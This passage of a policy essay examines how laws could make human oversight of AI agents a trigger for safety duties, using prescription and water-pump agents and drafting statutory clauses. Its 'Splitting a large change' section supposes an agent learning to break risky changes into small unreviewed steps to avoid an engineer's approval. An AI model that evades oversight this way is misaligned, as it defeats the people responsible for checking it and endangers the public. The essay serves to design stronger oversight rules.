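Oversight matters much more for accidents, because the same model can be far more dangerous in one workplace than in another. Suppose two hospitals each use the same agent to renew 5,000 prescriptions a month, and 10 of the renewals at each hospital contain a dangerous error. At the first hospital, a pharmacist checks each prescription before it goes out and catches 7 of the 10, so 3 reach patients. At the second, no one checks them, so all 10 reach patients.

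The other five triggers apply equally to these two hospitals, because both use the same model from the same developer for the same purpose, and the agent can issue the same drugs. If the pharmacist's oversight doesn't affect a hospital's duties, both hospitals owe the same ones. The first may then decide that it cannot afford to meet those duties and keep the pharmacist, and its patients would be worse off without one.

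The pharmacist's checks are already part of the agent's power to act if the software prevents the agent from issuing a prescription without approval. But the agent's permissions would be the same if the pharmacist approved everything unread, and 10 dangerous prescriptions would then reach patients. A regulator has to examine oversight to find out whether the pharmacist is reviewing the prescriptions.

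The two arguments are compatible because they concern different risks. The committee's analysis of SB 833 distinguishes malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm, from malfunctions, in which a model causes harm during its intended use. A supervisor can reduce malfunctions but may also be the person misusing the model. A law could therefore require securing model weights and testing for weapons knowledge whether or not a model is supervised, and let oversight affect only the duties meant to prevent malfunctions.

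### Three ways to combine the triggers

The first design combines oversight with area of use. For example, a law could apply to systems that issue prescriptions unless a competent person approves each one. It would cover the second hospital but not the first. Most companies would never have to measure their oversight, because their systems, such as spam filters or holiday-booking agents, would be outside the listed area. But a hospital within the area could escape all the duties by using a token reviewer, so the law would need strict rules for proving oversight.

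In the second design, the law applies based on the agent's area of use or power to act, and how strict it is depends on oversight. Both hospitals would have to test the agent and keep records. The second hospital might also have to audit a sample of the agent's prescriptions every week and cap the doses it can prescribe. The first hospital could reduce these extra duties by showing that its pharmacist catches errors, but it would still have to test the agent and keep records.

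This design makes avoidance less profitable. If all the duties cost a company $250,000 a year, but only $50,000 depends on oversight, hiring a token reviewer saves at most $50,000 rather than the full amount. That may still be more than the reviewer costs, so companies would have to prove that their oversight works under this design too. The basic duties also still apply when a company or regulator makes an honest mistake about oversight.

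Under the third design, oversight matters only after a model passes a capability threshold. A regulator would first ask whether the model could, say, carry out a serious cyberattack. If so, its developer would have to guard against misuse, no matter who supervised the model. Companies that deployed it without adequate supervision would have additional duties to guard against accidents. The difficult questions about oversight would then arise for relatively few models, and hiring a reviewer would not remove the developer's duties.

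The main weakness of this design is that it would not cover the prescription agent if the agent ran on an ordinary model that could not carry out an attack. Neither hospital would then have to answer questions about oversight, although 10 dangerous prescriptions a month would be reaching the second hospital's patients. The third design therefore suits laws about catastrophes, while the second suits laws about accidents at work, in hospitals or in public services.

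### SB 833 and critical infrastructure

California's SB 833, which had not become law by March 2026, would use where AI is deployed as its trigger and make human oversight a duty. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) covers AI that a state agency uses to operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. A person would have to monitor the system in real time and approve "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. Staff responsible for this oversight would need annual training and would have to assess the system each year.

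Whether the bill applies does not depend on how much human oversight a system has. But the bill leaves out most private infrastructure, because its duties fall only on state agencies. The committee's examples include the California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's electricity grid and was preparing to use AI to manage outages. It is a nonprofit corporation, so the bill may not cover it.

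SB 833 has an exception that makes its oversight requirement less strict. If the agency's oversight staff decide that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency may review the system's actions periodically instead. The committee says this lets agencies suit oversight to their circumstances. Some flexibility is necessary for tasks as fast as balancing a power grid.

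However, the exception reverses the logic of the second design. A system that acts too quickly for human approval gets a lighter oversight duty, and the bill adds no other safeguard. The bill still requires real-time monitoring, but a person cannot stop an action that is over in a few milliseconds. It could instead require such systems to have preset limits, an automatic shutdown and more frequent testing. It could also require agencies to justify each use of the exception to the Department of Technology, because the bill does not define "disruptive" and an agency's own staff decide what qualifies.

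### Senator Warner's bill on agents

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which he released in June 2026, concerns agents that act for consumers, such as by shopping or booking trips. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that the draft would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to operate like fiduciaries, such as trustees, who must act in another person's interests.

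This places the bill closest to a trigger based on area of use and power to act. Fiduciary duties do not normally depend on how closely the client watches. A lawyer owes loyalty even to a client who reads every letter. Similarly, a shopping agent that secretly favours a retailer paying it commission harms its user even if the user approves each purchase, because the user does not see the cheaper offers that the agent left out.

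Oversight could still help determine how strict some duties are in a law like this. An agent that can spend $5,000 without asking needs stronger protection against fraud than one that must get consent for each payment. But the duty of loyalty should apply to both. If the law defined an "agent" by limited human oversight, a company could argue that a confirmation button exempted its product from the entire law.

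### The federal frontier AI proposals

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, resembles the third design but uses computation instead of tested capability. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covers developers of models above 10^26 operations only if they have more than $50 million in revenue, and its definition of catastrophic risk largely follows the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office puts the threshold for the heavier duties, including outside audits, at $500 million in revenue.

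Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte introduced part of the draft as the separate FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Like California's SB 53, the Act refers to conduct with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" when defining harm. But it adds cyber weapons to a separate clause on help with weapons, which has no oversight condition. A gang that closely supervised a model while using it to build a cyber weapon could therefore fall within the federal definition, whereas its supervision might take the attack outside SB 53's definition. This partly solves the problem of supervisors who misuse the system.

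The FRONTIER Act also requires large developers to set their own risk thresholds and assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. This does not fix the trigger, because the requirement applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not need an assessment. A better version would also cover any model that passes a capability test set by the regulator, however little computation its training took. The EU's power to designate models below its computation threshold is a precedent.

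Neither proposal is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

If Congress passed the Great American AI Act as drafted, it would also limit which triggers states could use. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but could still regulate their use. SB 53 would probably be unenforceable then, while a law on how hospitals supervise prescription agents would probably remain enforceable. It is less clear whether a state could enforce a law requiring developers to build an approval step into an agent before release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to apply the restriction to more than the existing frontier AI laws, and the draft's definition of development includes deciding before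 deployment whether a model meets safety thresholds. A state that wanted to keep an oversight trigger would therefore be safer placing the duty on the hospital than on the developer.

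## Testing a draft definition on one AI agent

Suppose a water utility in an American city lets an AI agent run its pumps. Every half hour, or 48 times a day, the agent writes a new schedule for filling the hilltop tanks that keep the city's water under pressure. About twice a day, it also edits the control software that tells each pump when to start and stop.

The example goes only slightly beyond current practice. *Strides in energy efficiency*, a utility's newsletter, describes software that gives control staff a full pump and valve schedule every 30 minutes. Water Source's *How a major water provider used AI to cut pump-station energy costs* describes a Melbourne Water trial in which an AI system applied its own pump settings in real time. Letting an agent edit control software goes further than either. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*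 (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner bodies, advises infrastructure operators to limit AI's active control of equipment "without a human in the loop".

The utility could supervise the agent in four ways:

- An engineer approves every change before it takes effect.
- An engineer approves only the changes that the agent marks as risky.
- An operator watches a dashboard around the clock and can stop the agent.
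- Another AI model watches the agent, and staff read a weekly report.

A utility may move from one arrangement to another as it comes to trust the system. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a design for Jordan's water network that starts with alerts for operators, moves on to recommendations that need their approval, and ends with autonomous control under human oversight.

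### Six tests and one harmful change

One evening the agent sets the pumps to start refilling a tank when it is 40% full instead of 60%, so that it can wait for cheaper electricity. It does not mark the change as risky. Demand is high the next morning, the tank runs low, and pressure drops in the highest streets, where contaminated groundwater can now seep into leaking pipes. Assume the staff are competent and attentive, but nobody foresees the problem.

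The table applies six tests to this change by analogy. The tests come from California's vetoed and enacted frontier AI bills, EU trading rules, the UK's law on automated vehicles, European privacy law, and the EU AI Act's exemption for systems whose results get "proper human review". "Covered" means the change would count as too lightly supervised under that test, so safety duties would apply.

| Test | Engineer approves every change | Engineer approves marked changes | Operator watches dashboard | AI monitor and weekly report |
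|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was human oversight "limited"? | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Was there "no meaningful" human oversight? | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Covered |
| Did software set any parameter? | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Was nobody monitoring with a view to immediate intervention? | Unclear | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Was the decision solely automated? | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
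| Did nobody properly review the output? | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

None of these laws would apply to the utility. The trading, vehicle and privacy rules concern other activities, and SB 53 puts its duties on AI developers, not their customers. The EU AI Act classifies some safety components used in supplying water as high-risk, but this utility is in the United States.

All six tests cover the AI monitor. Five of them depend on whether a person is checking the agent, and the people who read the weekly report may learn of an action seven days late. The sixth, the trading test, covers all four arrangements because the agent chose the refill level in each, so it cannot distinguish the most careful utility from the least careful.

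The tests' results differ most for the dashboard. The operator is ready to intervene, which satisfies the vehicle test, but took no part in the decision to lower the refill level, so that decision counts as solely automated under the privacy test. The result of the "limited" test is unclear because SB 1047's wording mentions intervention as well as supervision. Supervision was continuous here, but intervention was arguably limited because nobody approved anything.

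Whether the dashboard is good enough depends on how quickly a change can cause harm. The tank takes all night to empty, so the operator has hours to notice. An edit to the control software that stops a large pump abruptly can send a pressure surge through the pipes and burst a main within seconds. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. None of the six tests distinguishes slow changes from fast ones.

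If the agent has already sent the pumps their instructions for the next six hours, the operator's stop button will also switch off the agent without cancelling those instructions. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* takes its title from this problem.

If the engineer sees only the changes the agent marks, the "no meaningful" test is unclear, because the engineer supervises the agent but did not review the harmful change. On the more natural reading, the test concerns oversight of the harmful act and would cover this case. The arrangement is also weak in practice, because an agent that underestimates a risk will both make the harmful change and fail to show it to the engineer. The Jordanian design holds back decisions in which the agent has low confidence, but it also requires an operator to approve critical functions, which still works as a safeguard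 when the agent is confident and wrong.

Where the engineer approves every change, the result of the UK vehicle test is unclear. The engineer may approve a change and go home before the tank runs low, so approving is not the same as monitoring. But the test also requires that equipment, not an individual, be in control, and an agent that needs permission for every change is arguably not in control. If the engineer approved changes without reading them, the four "not covered" results in that column would probably all become "covered".

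### A first draft

A clause can avoid much of this disagreement by naming the changes that matter and letting human review affect only some of the duties:

1. This section applies to a water utility whose AI system can make a covered change. A covered change is one that alters a pump's daily running time by more than 10%, alters a tank's refill level by more than 5 percentage points, or alters control software in any way.
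2. The utility must enforce safety limits that the AI system cannot change, log every change under the AI system's own identity, and report serious failures.
3. The regulator shall presume that human review of covered changes is inadequate. Unless the utility rebuts this presumption, it must also test each covered change in simulation before the change takes effect, and commission an outside audit every year.
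4. The utility rebuts the presumption by proving that a qualified person with authority to refuse approved each covered change before it took effect.

Paragraph 1 depends on what the system can do, which an inspector can mostly determine from its permissions. The percentages are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set them with engineers' advice. They exclude small adjustments, so assume that only 10 of the day's 48 schedules contain a covered change. Software edits have no minimum size because changing a single character can turn "start below 40%" into "start above 40%". With the two daily software edits, the utility has 12 covered changes a day.

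The duties in paragraph 2 apply under all four arrangements. In Melbourne Water's trial, rules in the local control system similarly kept the AI within set parameters. The agent in this example can edit control software, so its limits have to be somewhere it cannot access. CISA recommends the separate identity in the log, which lets an inspector tell the agent's changes from those made by staff.

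Only the utility whose engineer approves every change can rebut the presumption. Under the other arrangements, the utility must also run the simulations and pay for the audit. An AI monitor might help enforce the limits in paragraph 2, but it cannot replace the person in paragraph 4.

### Approving in bulk

The utility could have the agent prepare the next day's 12 covered changes by 5 p.m., and an engineer could then select them all and click "approve" once. Because a qualified person with authority to refuse would have approved each change before it took effect, the utility would avoid the simulations and the audit with about a minute of work a day.

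Banning the review of changes in groups would make things worse, because changes in a schedule depend on one another. An engineer who sees only the tank's new refill level can't tell whether another pump will make up the difference. The clause should therefore let the engineer look at the changes together but require a decision on each. A revised paragraph 4 would read:

4. The utility rebuts the presumption by proving that, before each covered change took effect, a qualified person with authority to refuse it:
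   - saw its predicted effect, and current readings that did not come from the AI system;
   - recorded a separate decision and a reason;
   - was within the regulator's published limit on reviews per day; and
   - had passed a test with planted faulty changes in the past year.

An engineer could still paste the same reason 12 times. The planted changes are meant to catch this, but they can only do so if they are mixed in with real changes without notice.

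### Splitting a large change into small ones

The utility could instead have the agent lower the tank's refill level from 60% to 40% in five steps of four points, one each evening. No step exceeds five points, so none is a covered change. Nobody reviews or simulates any of them, and the tank ends up just as low.

This can happen without anyone at the utility intending it. If the agent's developer trains it to cut costs quickly, and large changes have to wait for an engineer, the agent may learn to make small ones instead. Trading firms face a similar problem when they recalibrate their algorithms. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) asks them to manage the risk that minor changes accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested.

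Adding up all the changes made within a week would not solve the problem, because the agent could spread them over a month. It is better to measure from the last value that someone checked:

5. The utility must measure each change from the last value that a person reviewed under paragraph 4 or that the utility tested under paragraph 3. Until there is such a value, it must measure from the value in use when the AI system started work. It must add together changes to tanks that serve the same district.

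The agent can still take the first step, from 60% to 56%, without review. The second step would bring the total to eight points, so it is a covered change no matter how long the agent waits between steps. The last sentence of the paragraph deals with changes split across several tanks. Lowering five equal tanks by four points each removes as much stored water as lowering one of them by 20.

The new paragraph also creates some work unrelated to avoidance. Tank levels often need to change with the seasons, and gradual adjustments that once stayed under the threshold would now reach it every few weeks.

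### Approving a plan but not its actions

An engineer could spend two hours examining a plan to cut pumping costs by 15% this month while keeping pressure safe, and approve it. The agent would then carry out the plan through about 360 covered changes, including the one to the tank. The utility would argue that the plan was the change and that the engineer reviewed it thoroughly.

This approval is harder to dismiss than the bulk approval because the engineer did some real work, but the engineer never saw the new refill level. Some systems make this kind of approval particularly natural. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), agents built on large language models produce targets, such as forecasts of water demand, and a separate program turns them into pump and valve settings in real time. An engineer could approve every target without seeing any of the settings.

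A further paragraph would stop the utility from counting such an approval:

6. An approval counts only if it names the equipment, the new setting or code, and the time at which the change takes effect. It lapses if the change has not taken effect within 24 hours.

The engineer can still approve a plan that lists its actions, such as eight pump changes for tomorrow's water main repair. The time limit is needed because a schedule that was safe with full tanks may be unsafe two days later.

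### What remains unclear

The hardest remaining question is when a rule counts as an action. Suppose the agent writes "if the tank falls below 50%, start pump 7", and an engineer approves the code. Ordinary control software consists largely of such rules, and requiring approval each time the pump starts would be absurd. But the agent could also write "start pump 7 whenever the forecast exceeds the figure in this table", and then update the table. The engineer has approved the code, yet the agent still decides when the pump runs. A regulator could treat every figure that the agent can later change as a setting, but it would have to work out how much each figure affects a pump's running time.

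Emergencies are also a problem. If a main bursts at 3 a.m., the agent should not have to wait for an engineer before stopping the pump that feeds it. The clause could let the agent stop a pump without approval but not restart it. The Great Lakes – Upper Mississippi River Board's *Recommended Standards for Water Works* (2012), written by regulators from ten US states and Ontario, contain a similar policy for unattended treatment plants. A plant must shut down automatically on every major alarm and must not restart automatically. However, stopping a pump is not always the safe choice in a distribution network, because the same pump may supply fire hydrants.

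A broader exception for emergencies could cover most of the cases the rule is meant for. The exception in California's SB 833 might do so, because it applies when approval would be "substantially disruptive". Before amendments agreed with the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, the bill excused only existing systems, and only if human oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". The older wording is a better starting point because it identifies the harm that would justify acting first. Neither version has been tested in practice, since a committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026.

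The word "each" in paragraph 4 is clear but harsh, because the utility makes about 4,380 covered changes a year and missing a single review would defeat its proof. Allowing it to miss 1% would leave about 44 changes a year unreviewed, and those could include all the most dangerous ones. A fairer rule would let the utility keep its position if it reviews or reverses a missed change within a day and reports the lapse.

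"Qualified" is vague too. Reviewing a schedule takes knowledge of how water moves through the network, but reviewing an edit to the control software takes programming skill, and a small utility may have nobody with both.

### What a careful utility would pay

Suppose a sound review takes 10 minutes for a schedule and 45 minutes for a software edit. Reviewing the 12 covered changes then takes 190 minutes a day, or about 1,160 hours a year. At $80 an hour, this costs roughly $92,000 a year. Without the thresholds in paragraph 1, the engineer would have to review all 48 schedules, which would raise the cost to about $277,000.

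If the simulations and the audit cost $150,000 a year, a utility that reviews carefully saves about $58,000. But it saves nothing at first, because it cannot prove that its reviews work before it has done any. The Great Lakes standards require a demonstration period of at least six months, with a certified operator on duty, before a treatment plant can run unattended. If a similar period applied here, the utility would pay for both the reviews and the additional duties for half a year, which would add about $75,000.

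These figures also apply only if covered changes can wait for working hours. Keeping a qualified reviewer available around the clock would cost about $700,000 a year. Melbourne Water's trial cut energy costs at a pump station by a fifth. At that rate, a utility that spends $2 million a year on electricity for pumping would save $400,000. Daytime review would use up nearly a quarter of that saving, and constant review would cost far more than the agent saves. Most utilities would probably either let the agent make small adjustments at night and hold covered changes until morning, or accept the additional duties.

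Some systems act too often for people to realistically review their actions. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product that adjusts pumps and chemical dosing more often than most staff have time to. A system that made a covered change every five minutes would make 288 a day, and reviewing them at 10 minutes each would take 48 hours.

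These sums leave out a benefit of the reviews. CISA notes that involving operators in decisions keeps them trained, which is critical in an emergency, and that staff who rely too much on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. A utility that chooses simulations and an audit instead of reviews would have to maintain those skills some other way.

The clause is hardest on the utility with the dashboard. That utility already pays an operator to watch the agent day and night, and the operator might well have noticed the tank's water level falling. The additional duties still apply, so the utility may decide to stop paying for the operator. A legislature could let monitoring count as oversight of schedule changes if the utility shows that the operator has enough time to notice a problem and reverse it before pressure drops. The utility would have to calculate that time for each tank,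 and software edits would still need approval in advance.
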